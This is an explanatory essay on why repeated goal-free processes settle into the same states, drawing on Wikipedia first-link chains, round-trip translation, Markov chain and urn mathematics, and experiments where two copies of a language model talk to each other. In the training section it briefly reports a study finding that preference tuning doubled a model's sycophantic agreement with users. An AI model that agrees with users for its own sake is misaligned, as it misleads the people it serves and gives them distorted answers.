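# Why repeated processes without a goal settle into the same states: link-following, iterated translation and language models talking to themselves

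## What a goal-free repeated process is

An iterated process applies the same step repeatedly, each time to its previous result. The state of the process is whatever the step is currently working on. A calculator can find a square root this way, by repeatedly improving a guess, but someone chose that step because it leads to the root. A goal-free process has no task, target or stopping rule from outside, and nobody chose its step for where it leads. Some goal-free processes still settle into the same few states from a great many starting points. This happens in settings that seem to have little in common.

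Suppose a reader opens any article in the English Wikipedia, clicks the first link in its main text (skipping links in brackets or italics), and does the same on each article that opens. Most of these chains reach the article "Philosophy". The step is the click, and the state is the current article, which is the only thing that carries over to the next round.

Another example is using a translation program to translate an English sentence into Italian and back, then repeating this with the result. The state is the English wording, and one step is two translations. Only the new wording goes into the next step, so whatever the first step lost stays lost. A single step can lose a lot. One engine of the early 2000s turned "Select this link to look at our home page" into "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". Such loops can settle too. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn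 LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites earlier work in which repeated paraphrasing ended up alternating between two versions.

The third case is self-talk, in which a chatbot talks to a copy of itself. The state is the conversation so far, and each step adds one reply, which becomes part of the input to the next step. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, the long report published alongside the model, Anthropic described connecting two instances of the model with little more than an invitation to do as they pleased. Within 30 turns, most of the conversations had drifted into mutual gratitude and spiritual language.

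That last case differs from the other two because a chatbot works from the whole transcript, whereas someone clicking through Wikipedia can forget every article but the current one without changing where the chain goes. The transcript gets longer with every turn, so self-talk never returns to an earlier state. "Settling" in self-talk therefore has to mean that the latest message, or the kind of message, comes back. A chatbot can also answer the same message differently each time, while the first link in an article stays the same until an editor changes it.

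### How a language model produces text

Link-following needs no more explanation than this. Self-talk does, because its step is a large piece of machinery.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", the book's example model gives "all" a 44 per cent chance, "the" 33, "your" 15 and "that" 8. To produce text, a program draws one word at random according to those chances, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Once "all" has been added, "the" becomes the most likely next word, at 77 per cent. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference hardly matters here.) Producing a single reply is therefore already an iterated process, in which the state is the text so far and each step adds one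 token. When a model talks to itself, this process runs inside a second loop, in which each step adds a whole reply.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture defines it as a number T by which the program divides the model's raw score for each token before turning the scores into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. In the example above, T = 1 leaves "all" at 44 per cent, T = 0.5 lifts it to about 58, and T = 2 lowers it to about 35. As T approaches zero, the program always takes the most likely token, so the same text should always get the same continuation.

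In practice, setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee the same output every time. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran xAI's Grok 4 three times at temperature zero with no assigned task. One run built a project, another investigated its own creativity, and the third philosophized about its own nature. A human operator answered the model's messages, and those replies could have caused some of the differences. Commercial services also don't always compute the same result from the same input.

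A language model on its own stores nothing between calls, so whoever runs it has to resend the conversation each time. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once. Jurafsky and Martin put typical limits at tens or hundreds of thousands of words, or more. Thirty turns of chat usually fit, so the opening message is still in the input at the end, along with every repetition since. Once two copies of a model have exchanged the same line twenty times, that line makes up most of the recent text from which the model predicts.

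### From text predictor to assistant

Training has two main parts. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and the habits of many kinds of document. Prompting works because answers are likely continuations of questions. Jurafsky and Martin point out that after "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" and "A:", "Charles" is a probable next word, and "Darwin" is a probable word after that. But a model with only this training continues any document the way such documents usually continue, so it may well follow a customer's question with another customer's question.

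Post-training is what turns the predictor into an assistant. The report on *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models whose makers document each stage, lists supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built around models of the same line, gives compact definitions of all three:

- Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training, but on pairs of a prompt and a good response. The model learns to follow instructions and to format its answers.
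- Preference training uses two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and one as rejected, and shifts the model towards the chosen kind. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a second model to score responses as people would. Direct preference optimization skips the second model and learns from the pairs themselves.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems whose answers a fixed rule can check, such as school mathematics, and rewards only the attempts that pass.

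*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that teams building models for checkable reasoning and agent work often skip the preference training stage. This is one reason to expect different models to behave differently when they have no task.

Preference training deserves the most attention here because it can teach a model things that nobody deliberately put in the data. Much of the preference data for Olmo 3 paired an answer from a large model, marked as chosen, with one from a much smaller model, marked as rejected. Nothing in this method singles out agreement with the user. Yet *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with the user for its own sake) more than doubled after this stage. Later reinforcement learning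 did not remove it. This is one fairly small model, but it shows how training can leave an assistant inclined to agree with whoever is speaking.

### How two copies talk to each other

A chat model receives a conversation as a list of labelled messages. The first is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from whoever runs the model. Messages labelled as the user's then alternate with messages labelled as the assistant's. The self-talk runs in *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (aryaj, Nanda and Rajamanoharan, 2026) used the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant".

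A short script passes messages between the two copies. It first sends copy A the seed prompt, which is the opening instruction of the run, as though a user had typed it. When A replies, the script stores the reply in A's list as the assistant's message and in B's list as the user's message. B then replies, and the script does the same in reverse. Each list therefore has its own copy's words under "assistant" and the partner's under "user", because the ordinary chat format has no label for another copy of the model.

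The two sides don't have to start with the same information. In *What happens when we remove safety-conscious refusal tendencies from a model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, B never receives the seed prompt, so its transcript begins with A's answer to that prompt.

Whether a copy treats its partner as a person or a program depends on the model and on what the prompt tells it. In Anthropic's transcripts, the copies greet "another AI model" in their opening messages, so they knew they were talking to an AI. A reader commenting on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* reported that smaller Claude models often struggle to accept that they are talking to another Claude when no system prompt explains it. The same reader suspected that the runs with Claude Opus 4.5 had used a more informative system prompt than the stated one, because both copies seemed to know immediately. In one of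 those runs, a copy claimed that it had been the human all along. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, a blogger's account of a weekend spent connecting two Claudes, describes them arguing over which is the real Claude, or working out the arrangement and greeting the person who set it up.

Most experiments end the conversation after a fixed number of turns, often 30. The LessWrong set-up runs for 50 but stops early after six identical messages in a row, to save computing time. Neither rule gives the models a goal, but being unable to end the conversation does affect what they write. When Anthropic let the copies of Claude Opus 4 end the conversation themselves, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had already reached philosophy and thanks, but not the emoji and the silences. Some of what looks strange in late self-talk appears because the script keeps sending the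 model messages after it has said goodbye.

### Why "goal-free" needs care

No one gives a self-talk run a task, but every run starts from a prompt, and even a loosely worded prompt is an instruction. One of the five seed prompts that aryaj and colleagues used was "No constraints. What would you like to explore?" A model trained to follow instructions will respond by choosing a topic to explore.

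In Szeider's experiment, each agent worked alone, and the output of each cycle became the input to the next. The system prompt told the agents they had no external task and could do what they wanted, but it also described each one as "designed for continuous exploration". In all six runs on OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the agents promptly gave themselves projects. One o3 agent set itself the objective to "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration", repeating the prompt's phrase. A Gemini agent asked the operator what it was for, was told that the point was to see "what emerges", and chose emergence as its first subject of study. Because both choices echo wording the agents were given, neither is good evidence of what the model does when nobody is steering it.

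It is harder to say how much of the result comes from the wording of the prompt. Aryaj and colleagues found that the end states, the kinds of exchange the conversations finished in, were roughly consistent across their five seed prompts. But all five are versions of "do whatever you like", so this is a weak test. In a better test, Ko and Geiping had two copies of the same model debate controversial topics from opposing sides, then repeated the exercise with both copies in a neutral "discussant" role. In both setups, conversations from different models moved apart into regions characteristic of each model. The role made less difference than the model, although the neutral discussants were still told to discuss.

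The model also brings a trained habit of offering help. When aryaj and colleagues started two copies of GPT-5.2 talking about rock climbing, one copy asked what kind of climbing the other did, at what level, and what it hoped to improve, so that it could tailor its advice. The other answered that it didn't climb but could certainly help, and asked much the same three questions back. Normally a user brings a problem and the assistant works on it, but here both copies kept offering help although neither had a problem. Some models may have been trained on similar conversations. The preference data for Olmo 3 include 5,000 multi-turn examples labelled "self talk", which suggests that at least one open model had seen something like this before.

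"Goal-free" means that no goal is set from outside. Each step can still favour one direction, and in a model with post-training it certainly does, but that doesn't show that the model was aiming for the end state. One reader of the post by aryaj and colleagues wondered whether GPT-5.2's drift into engineering might reveal a preference, since only the model is steering when two copies talk. Another replied that local habits would be enough, as when a person finishes a bowl of crisps one at a time without wanting to eat the whole bowl. The second reader seems right, at least about what the transcripts alone can show. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes some conversations that look much more like drift than pursuit of a goal. The copies begin by inventing a small task together, the task fades within a few turns, and then they either try to finish or go round in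 loops.

All of these cases raise two questions that are easy to confuse: why the process settles at all, and why it settles where it does. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests a partial answer to each for Claude: repeatedly building on its own output magnifies any slight bias a model has, and Claude has a slight bias towards talk of consciousness and bliss. On that account, a model with a slight bias towards flow charts would settle just as surely, but into flow charts. The two questions are easier to separate in the case of Wikipedia. If the first link of every article were replaced with a link to another article chosen at random, a reader who kept clicking first links would still end up going in a circle, because the number of articles is finite and returning to one means repeating everything that followed it. But there would be no reason to expect that circle to include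 "Philosophy".

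## The mathematics of settling down

### When each state has one fixed successor

The argument that following first links must lead in a circle works for any process with a finite number of states, as long as each state always leads to the same next state. With n states, a path revisits a state within n steps. Mathematicians call the part before the repetition the tail and the repeating part the cycle. A fixed point is a cycle with one state.

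*A limit theorem for the six-length of random functional graphs* (Leckey and Wormald, 2018) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Each step squares a whole number from 0 to 4 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 5. Starting from 2 gives 4, then 1 (because 16 leaves a remainder of 1), then 1 again. Starting from 3 also gives 4 and then 1, while 0 stays at 0. The process has two fixed points, 0 and 1. The basin of 1 contains 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the basin of 0 contains only 0.

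When each state has only one successor, two paths that meet can't separate again, so basins never overlap. Mungan and Witten (2019), in *Cyclic annealing as an iterated random map*, use this to show that any connected group of states contains exactly one cycle. They were studying disordered solids that, when repeatedly deformed back and forth, often end up going through the same internal rearrangements in every round.

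A process can end in a cycle without settling. On a clock face, the step "add one hour" takes every starting hour through the same cycle of twelve states. Cloutier and Holden show in *Mapping the Discrete Logarithm* that whenever no two states share a successor, every state already lies on a cycle. A process can settle only if its step merges states, so that different states lead to the same next one. Round-trip translation does this whenever two English wordings come back as the same sentence.

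### What chance alone produces

A random map is a good benchmark for judging how surprising it is that most paths end in the same place. In such a map, each state's successor is chosen at random from all n states with equal probability. Flajolet and Odlyzko (1990) found in *Random mapping statistics* that the largest basin holds on average about 76 per cent of all the states, a result that Mutafchiev and Finch (2025) quote in *Large Components and Trees of Random Mappings*. Mungan and Witten drew one such map with 100 states, and its three basins held 95, 4 and 1 states.

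Even very large maps have few basins. The average number is about half the natural logarithm of n, plus 0.6, which comes to between eight and nine for seven million states (about the number of articles in the English Wikipedia). Mungan and Witten give a rough argument for this. A new state added to an existing map starts its own basin only if it leads to itself, which has a chance of 1 in n + 1. Otherwise it joins the basin of the state it leads to, and it is most likely to join the largest basin because that one contains the most states. The argument explains why big basins get bigger, but it overcounts the basins about twofold because it ignores old states that might lead to the new one and so join two basins together.

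Random maps also have bottlenecks. Mutafchiev and Finch report a result from Xavier Gourdon's doctoral thesis that, on average, about 48 per cent of all states enter their cycle at the same point. So if most Wikipedia articles lead to one place, and many of them arrive through one article, that alone needs no special explanation, because a Wikipedia with random first links would probably show much the same pattern.

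A random map would have far longer paths. After k steps through different states, the chance that the next step lands on one of them is about k/n, and the cumulative chance of a repeat becomes substantial once k is around √n. The tail, which is the part of the path before the cycle, averages √(πn/8) steps. The cycle has the same average length, because a path is equally likely to rejoin itself at any point. For seven million states, that is about 1,660 steps to reach the cycle and another 1,660 to go round it. The chains that lead to "Philosophy" are much shorter. Very short cycles are also unusual in a random map of this size, where only about one start in a thousand would end in a cycle of one or two states.

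Hubs are one possible reason for short paths. Every article has one outgoing first link, so the average number of incoming first links is also one, but some articles receive thousands and many receive none. Leckey and Wormald measure this inequality by σ², the variance of the number of incoming links, and show that the mean tail is √(πn/8σ²). In a plain random map, σ² is about 1. If it were 100, the mean tail would be a tenth as long. It would have to be nearly 7,000 to bring the average for seven million articles down to 20 clicks. The formula assumes that the links are otherwise random and that no single hub is too dominant. It therefore leaves out any ordering among real links that could also shorten paths, for instance if first links tend to point towards more general subjects.

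### Random steps and long-run shares

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same state can have several successors. The standard model for this is the Markov chain, in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state. A Markov chain can keep moving forever without entering a cycle and still settle in a statistical sense, if the share of time it spends in each state approaches a fixed value. Those values form the stationary distribution.

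Suppose a conversation is always in one of two modes, "open" or "closing". An open conversation has a 10 per cent chance per turn of moving into the closing mode, where the speakers exchange thanks and farewells. A closing conversation has a 1 per cent chance per turn of opening up again. (These are illustrative numbers, not measurements.) In the long run, the traffic in the two directions has to balance:

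0.10 × (open share) = 0.01 × (closing share)

The closing share is therefore ten times the open share, which makes it 10/11, or 91 per cent.

If c is the probability of being in the closing mode now, the probability one turn later is 0.99c + 0.10(1 − c), or 0.10 + 0.89c. Each turn therefore multiplies the distance from the long-run probability, 10/11, by 0.89. For a conversation that starts open, the closing probability after t turns is (10/11) × (1 − 0.89^t). After 30 turns, 0.89^t is about 0.03 and the probability is 88 per cent. For a conversation that starts in the closing mode, it is 91 per cent, so the starting point hardly matters by then.

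An absorbing state is one that a chain can enter but never leave. *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models* (2025) treats the end of a text as an absorbing state, since nothing follows once a model has produced the end marker. If the closing state were absorbing, the chance of leaving it would be zero instead of 1 per cent, which makes little difference over a short run.

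| Turns | In closing mode, 1% chance of leaving | In closing mode, no chance of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 41% |
| 10 | 63% | 65% |
| 20 | 82% | 88% |
| 30 | 88% | 96% |
| 100 | 91% | over 99.9% |

Of twenty 30-turn conversations, we would expect about 18 to end in the closing mode if they can leave it and about 19 if they can't, so counting final states won't distinguish the two cases. Departures are also hard to observe, because a visit to the closing mode lasts 100 turns on average. Of the conversations that enter it at turn 10, 82 per cent stay there without a break until turn 30. A state is called metastable when the process can leave it but an observer seldom sees this happen.

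How fast the process settles also matters. If both chances are ten times smaller, 1 per cent to enter and 0.1 per cent to leave, the long-run share is still 91 per cent, but only 26 per cent of conversations that start open would be closing at turn 30. In a 30-turn experiment, a model that drifted this slowly could seem to have no end state, even if its end state were the same as a faster model's.

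*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026), which treats simple text predictors as Markov chains, gives the usual conditions for a chain to converge to a single stationary distribution wherever it starts. The chain must be able to get from every state to every other, and it must not be locked into a regular cycle. A chain that alternates between two states spends half its time in each, but the probability of finding it in one of them on a given step never settles at one half. If a chain has several groups of states that it can't leave once it enters, where it ends up depends on where it started and on chance. In theory, the starting point also stops mattering when each person in a sequence learns from the one before, and the result approaches what the learners expected in advance.

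The mixing time of a chain is the time it takes for the starting state to stop mattering. A chain can have a stationary distribution but a mixing time too long to wait for in practice.

A process can spend a large share of its time in a state that is easy to leave. One example is a walker on a connected network of two-way links who picks a link at random at each step. In the long run, the share of time the walker spends at each point is proportional to the number of links there. With these shares, each link carries the same traffic in both directions, so the shares don't change. In a star with one hub and three outer points, the hub has three of the six link ends, and the walker spends half its time there because it returns on every second step. It still leaves the hub on the next step after every visit. A snapshot of where many runs are at one moment could make a state that is often visited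 look hard to leave.

### Steps that bring states closer together

Some processes settle because each step shrinks the distance between any two states by at least some fixed factor. Such a step is called a contraction. For example, halving a number and adding 1 halves the distance between any two numbers. Starting from 10 gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, while starting from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. Both sequences approach 2, the step's only fixed point, meaning the only number it leaves unchanged. Provided the space has no gaps where the limit should be, every contraction has exactly one fixed point, and every path approaches it.

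A contraction also recovers from disturbances. If someone changes 2.01 to 7 halfway through, the error halves at every step and the process returns to 2. The same happens with the probabilities in the two-mode conversation, where each turn multiplies the distance from 91 per cent by 0.89, however large that distance is.

A fixed point with no contraction around it need not attract nearby values. Squaring leaves both 0 and 1 unchanged, but repeatedly squaring 0.99 gives roughly 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92, and the sequence continues down towards 0. Starting just above 1, it grows without limit. A process exactly at 1 therefore stays there, but the slightest disturbance sends it away for good. Squaring does contract around 0, which makes 0 an attractor whose basin includes every number between 0 and 1. A process can have several such local attractors, each with its own basin.

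Only a weaker result holds for Markov chains in general: putting two sets of starting probabilities through the same random step never makes them less alike, as measured by KL divergence, but may leave them equally different. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) apply this result to repeated rewriting in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. They add that a chain is sure to converge to one end state only if it has a single group of recurring states and does not cycle through them at a fixed interval, and that repeated rewriting guarantees neither condition.

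### When early accidents decide

The Pólya urn, a textbook model of reinforcement, settles even though no outcome is favoured in advance. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. After each random draw, the ball goes back in with another of the same colour. If the first ball drawn is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the second is also red, the chance rises to 3/4.

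Each new ball changes the proportions less than the one before, so the share of red settles down, but it can settle at any value. With this starting mixture, every number of reds from 0 to 100 is equally likely after 100 draws. As *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) explains, early random events determine where an individual run ends. Someone who watched only one urn settle at 70 per cent red might look in vain for a reason why 70 is special.

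The outcome depends on how strong the reinforcement is. In Pólya's urn, the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the number of balls of that colour. If the chance grows faster than that, a small lead grows until almost every draw has the same colour, and if it grows more slowly, leads shrink. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes the same pattern in a model of recommendations in which one user chooses between two items. Weak reinforcement balances the user's clicks between the items, while strong reinforcement eventually confines them to one.

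This suggests rerunning the process from the same start, with fresh randomness, as a test. A process with one attractor will end in the same place every time, whereas Pólya's urn will end somewhere different. If a language model's self-talk works like the urn, the subject it settles on is an accident of the first few messages, and ten runs should end on ten different subjects. If all ten end in gratitude, the accidents of one conversation can't explain the result.

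The test doesn't rule out reinforcement altogether. An urn that gains two balls after a red draw but only one after a blue draw ends up almost entirely red in every run, because reinforcement compounds the slight bias. A symmetric urn with strong reinforcement ends up either nearly all red or nearly all blue, as would a noisy process with two attractors. Disturbing the process distinguishes more of these cases. If Pólya's urn has settled at 70 per cent red and someone adds enough blue balls to bring it down to 50, later draws are as likely to lower the share as to raise it, so it has no tendency to return to 70.

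### Language models as Markov chains

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that a chatbot's language model can be described exactly as a Markov chain whose state is all the text in the context window. Each step adds a token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest one. This is a Markov chain because the next token depends only on the text in the window. The number of states is finite, roughly the vocabulary size raised to the power of the window length. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, that is more than 10 to the power 9,600.

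When a program samples at a positive temperature, every token has some chance of coming next. The model could therefore get from any full context window to any other, one token at a time. Zekri and colleagues prove that such a chain has exactly one stationary distribution, whatever the prompt. On this account, a model left running for long enough would leave every farewell loop it entered, and its opening instruction would eventually make no difference.

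The theorem's upper limit on the convergence time depends on ε, the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in one window's worth of tokens. The probabilities of all possible full windows must add up to one, so ε can't be larger than one divided by the number of those windows. For GPT-3, the theorem therefore gives no guarantee until the model has filled its window more than 10 to the power 9,600 times. Convergence may be faster, but the proof gives no reason to expect it within any real conversation.

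Zekri and colleagues also built a toy model with a vocabulary of two symbols, 0 and 1, and a window of three, which makes 14 possible states. The chain reached its stationary distribution after about 30 steps at temperature 2 and after about 300 at temperature 1. At 0.2 it had still not reached it after a million steps. Lowering the temperature can therefore keep even a chain this small near its start for a very long time.

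At temperature zero the steps are no longer random, so the argument about finite sets applies again. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) concludes that repetitive looping is a direct consequence of following fixed rules on a finite set of states. That is correct, but as with Wikipedia, it can't explain why the path to a loop is so short. A random map with as many states as GPT-3 would take around 10 to the power 4,800 steps to repeat itself. In an experiment by Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, GPT-2, an older and smaller model, was repeating a 19-token phrase within 576 tokens, and at a temperature above zero.

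### Why loops hold, and why they let go

Farid's explanation starts from the raw score that a model gives each possible next token. Inside a loop, the token that continues the repetition has the highest score. If that score exceeds the next-highest by Δ, the chance of leaving the loop at that token is roughly e^(−Δ/T), where T is the temperature. With Δ = 5, the chance is about 1 in 150 at temperature 1 and about 1 in 22,000 at temperature 0.5. Physicists use the same formula for how often random jolts knock a particle out of a hollow, with Δ as the height of the wall.

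The loop also becomes harder to escape the longer it lasts. Each repetition adds another copy of the phrase to the context, and earlier research that Farid cites found that the more often a sentence has already appeared, the more likely the model is to repeat it. This resembles an urn process in which drawing a ball of one colour makes that colour more likely to be drawn again.

Whether such a loop can last forever depends on how fast the chance of leaving shrinks. Suppose the chance is 1/2 after the first repetition, 1/3 after the second, 1/4 after the third, and so on. Then every run eventually leaves the loop, although 1 in 100 is still repeating after 99 repetitions. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of all runs never leave, even though leaving is possible at every step. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) therefore distinguishes three easily confused claims: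 that a loop can break at a given token, that it never becomes permanently locked, and that it is certain to end.

Farid measured the gaps in loops produced by GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of small models, and found that the gaps grew at first and then levelled off. When the gap levels off, plain temperature sampling is certain to break the loop eventually, but the average wait grows exponentially as the temperature falls. Larger models needed a higher temperature to get out of the same kind of loop. In one run at temperature 0.55, GPT-2 fell into two loops, stayed in each for more than a hundred tokens, and left both. Those loops were metastable, but this could not have been known from the first hundred repeated tokens alone.

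Many chatbots don't use plain temperature sampling. A common alternative, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough to reach a total probability of p, and discards the rest. Once the repeating token reaches p by itself, it is the only token left to choose, so the loop can't end. The result of Zekri and colleagues also no longer applies directly, because it assumes that every token has some chance of being chosen. So when a chatbot gets stuck, it may be partly because of the sampling program rather than the model.

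All of this describes exact, token-by-token repetition. A conversation can also settle more loosely, for example by expressing gratitude for 20 turns in changing words, and the theory explains much less about this. Farid's survey of which ideas from physics carry over to text generation lists escape from repetition loops as both proved and measured. It lists only as conjectures the ideas that different prompts lie in different basins and that long coherent stretches are metastable states.

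The theory is also hard to apply to self-talk because the transcript is usually still growing during a 30-turn run. The state is therefore the whole history, and as Farid points out, the usual results about stationary distributions don't apply directly. In the two-mode example, every closing conversation had the same 1 per cent chance of reopening, whether it had been closing for one turn or for twenty. In real self-talk, those two conversations have different transcripts and could have very different chances of reopening.

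### What earns the name attractor

For a contraction, the evidence that a state is an attractor is complete: the mathematics shows where every start leads and what every disturbance does. Nobody can prove that about a chatbot, so someone who calls an end state an attractor has to show it by experiment. That means showing at least that:

1. Conversations with many different openings end in this state. The openings need to differ in subject and tone.
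2. Repeated runs from the same opening end there too, which an urn's runs would not.
3. A conversation that has settled returns after a disturbance, such as an unexpected message on another subject.

The results also depend on how broadly the end state is defined. Nearly every run of nearly every chatbot will pass the first two tests if the end state is "friendly conversation", but almost none will if it is one exact sentence. Researchers should define the end state before reading the transcripts, because choosing the definition afterwards can make the runs seem to agree more than they do.

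Disturbance is the hardest of the three tests, and real systems can fail it after passing the other two. The solids that Mungan and Witten describe settle into a repeating sequence of rearrangements. But when researchers change how far they deform the material, the sequence breaks up. The solid eventually settles into a new sequence and generally doesn't return to the old one.

In a conversation the test is also harder to interpret. In round-trip translation, an experimenter can replace the sentence entirely, but in self-talk a new message joins a transcript that still contains everything said before it. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) therefore treats replacing text, appending text and dialogue as different kinds of process. In dialogue, a message also calls for a reply, and its effect depends on whether it is labelled as the user's or the assistant's. A single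 odd message may get one polite reply before the copies go back to saying goodbye. They could be returning to an attractor, or the 40 earlier messages could simply outweigh the new one. Similarly, adding ten balls to an urn of a thousand barely changes it, but the urn has no tendency to return to its earlier state. Varying the size of the disturbance can help distinguish these explanations. If a model comes back even after the experimenter has replaced most of the transcript, the accumulated history can't be the cause.

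Ko and Geiping call the regions where each model's self-talk ends "attractor-like basins", because the late replies stay within a limited region and reach a comparable one when the topic, the roles or the random seed changes. Changing the topic and the roles tests different starting points. They repeated selected settings with only three seeds, but the results still count against a simple urn. None of these checks disturbs a conversation after it has settled, so "attractor-like" fits the evidence better than "attractor".

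## Following links on Wikipedia

A program can follow the first links from every Wikipedia article and measure each basin exactly, whereas researchers can try only a sample of openings with a chatbot. Several people have run such programs since May 2008, when a Wikipedia user called Mark J. wrote a page about the effect.

### The rule and the counts

That page, Wikipedia's *Getting to Philosophy*, now gives the rule in full. Besides links in brackets or italics, the reader ignores fact boxes, links to other websites and links to pages that don't exist. The chain stops at "Philosophy", at a page with no links, or when it starts to repeat.

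The exclusions keep chains from getting stuck or sidetracked. Notes in italics would trap the reader between "World Trade Organization" and the list of other meanings of "WTO". Brackets often contain the name of a language, so the article on the Txorierri line, a Basque railway, would lead to "Basque language" instead of "Narrow-gauge railway". People left out the links that gave dull results, so the rule is a little less neutral than it looks, though nothing in it favours philosophy.

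According to the same page, 94.5 per cent of articles led to "Philosophy" in 2011 and 97 per cent in February 2016. Kelcey's *do all first links on wikipedia lead to philosophy?* (2011), one of the early counts, reports that about 3.5 million of roughly 3.6 million articles reached "Philosophy", most of them in 10 to 30 clicks. About half of the other 100,000 ended in small loops and half at missing pages. In one loop, "Sand fence" and "Snow fence" led to each other because each article explained its subject by comparing it with the other. The longest chain went through nearly a thousand lists of state leaders, one for each year from 1977 back to 1000, before reaching anything else. Excluding such lists, the furthest article Kelcey found was on the film "Violet & Daisy", 36 clicks away.

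### One path, click by click

hisham.hm's *Philosophy, the root of knowledge (in Wikipedia, at least!)* (2011), a blog post from the same summer, follows a chain of 19 clicks from Brian Stowell, a campaigner for the Manx language. The first click leads to the Isle of Man, and the next five lead to mostly broader subjects: "Crown Dependencies", "The Crown", "Corporation sole" (an office, such as the Crown, that the law treats as a person), "Legal personality" and "Entity".

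The second link at "Entity" was "Philosophy", but the first leads to "Existence". The chain then goes, oddly, through "Sense" and "Physiology" to "Science", and on through "Knowledge", "Fact", "Information" and "Sequence" to "Mathematics" and "Quantity". Some of these late clicks lead to a related topic rather than a more general one. For instance, "Quantity" leads to "Property (philosophy)", where the first link is "Modern philosophy", the field that uses the term. The next click reaches "Philosophy".

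Wikipedia's house style explains most of these clicks. Editors normally begin an article by defining its subject, as in "A moth is an insect". Under the site's Manual of Style, they should link there to broader or more elementary topics, or to the context that makes the subject notable. The first link is therefore often to the broader class, such as "insect". Lamprecht, Dimitrov and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating and Improving Navigability of Wikipedia*, describe many first links as "is-a" relations. They cite earlier work in which categories built from first links agreed closely with categories made by hand.

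The convention doesn't have to hold at every click. In Kelcey's chain from "Violet & Daisy", one click goes from "Unconscious mind" to "Germans", but the chain still reaches "Science" 11 clicks later.

The convention fails for the most general topics, because hardly anything is broader than "Knowledge" or "Existence". Editors still have to define them using other words, and those words have articles too, so the chain ends up looping among very general ideas. This explains why the loop is abstract, but not why it includes philosophy rather than, say, psychology.

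### Where the paths join

*Connecting every bit of knowledge* (Ibrahim, Danforth and Dodds, 2016) is the most detailed study of these paths. The researchers connected every article in the November 2014 English Wikipedia to its first link to form the First Link Network. In their example, "Train" leads to "Rail transport" and reaches "Philosophy" after 11 clicks. Their data had about 11 million entries because it included redirects, alternative titles that forward the reader to an article, so their totals are not comparable with counts of articles alone.

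They treated the network like a river system and counted how many paths flow through each article. This count can't rank the articles within a cycle, because every path that ends in the cycle passes through all of them. Their second measure, the traversal funnel, therefore counts each path only at the article where it enters the cycle. Of about 7.4 million paths, some 7.37 million entered at "Philosophy".

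Only 581 entries linked directly to "Philosophy". On average, each of those links carried more than 12,000 paths, though the paths were probably spread very unevenly among them. In Kelcey's data, 3.4 million of the 3.5 million successful chains arrived through the article "Modern philosophy", and about 3 million had passed through "Science". Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that "Philosophy" collects so many paths because first links lead from the specific to the general, not because many articles refer to it.

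The funnel count also depends on which other articles are in the cycle. Kelcey's 2011 cycle had 12 articles, including "Natural science" and "Science", so most paths would have entered it well before reaching "Philosophy". At most 100,000 paths could have entered at "Philosophy". By this measure, "Philosophy" would have been a minor article in 2011 and the dominant one three years later, although nearly every chain reached it in both years.

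### What chance would produce anyway

Gabella (2017), in *Cultural Structures of Knowledge from Wikipedia Networks of First Links*, followed the first links from all 5.4 million English articles on 1 August 2017. To test whether random first links would behave the same way, the table compares the results with a random map of the same size. The third row uses Kelcey's 2011 count.

| | English Wikipedia | Random map |
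|---|---|---|
| Share of articles in the largest basin | 94.3% | 76% on average |
| Average path until an article repeats | 18.5 | about 2,900 |
| Articles that are some article's first link | under 15% | 63% |
| Cycles of exactly two articles | at least 8 | 0.5 on average |

The large basin is the least surprising of these. In about a quarter of random maps this big, the largest basin would hold at least 94.3 per cent of the articles, and in about one in six it would hold at least 97 per cent. (For any share x above one half, the probability is artanh √(1 − x).)

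The short paths do need explaining. About six of the 18.5 steps are the cycle, so reaching it takes 12 or 13 clicks, compared with about 1,450 in a random map. Classification shortens paths because it needs few levels. If every class had ten members, seven levels would be enough for ten million articles. Real chains are longer because many clicks lead to an article at the same level instead of a broader one. The convention also explains the third row, since many articles share a class and few articles are classes. After one click, readers who started from 3.6 million different articles would be on only 500,000. The two-article cycles are mostly pairs that editors defined in terms of each other, such as "Monotheism" and "God", or "Port" and "Harbor".

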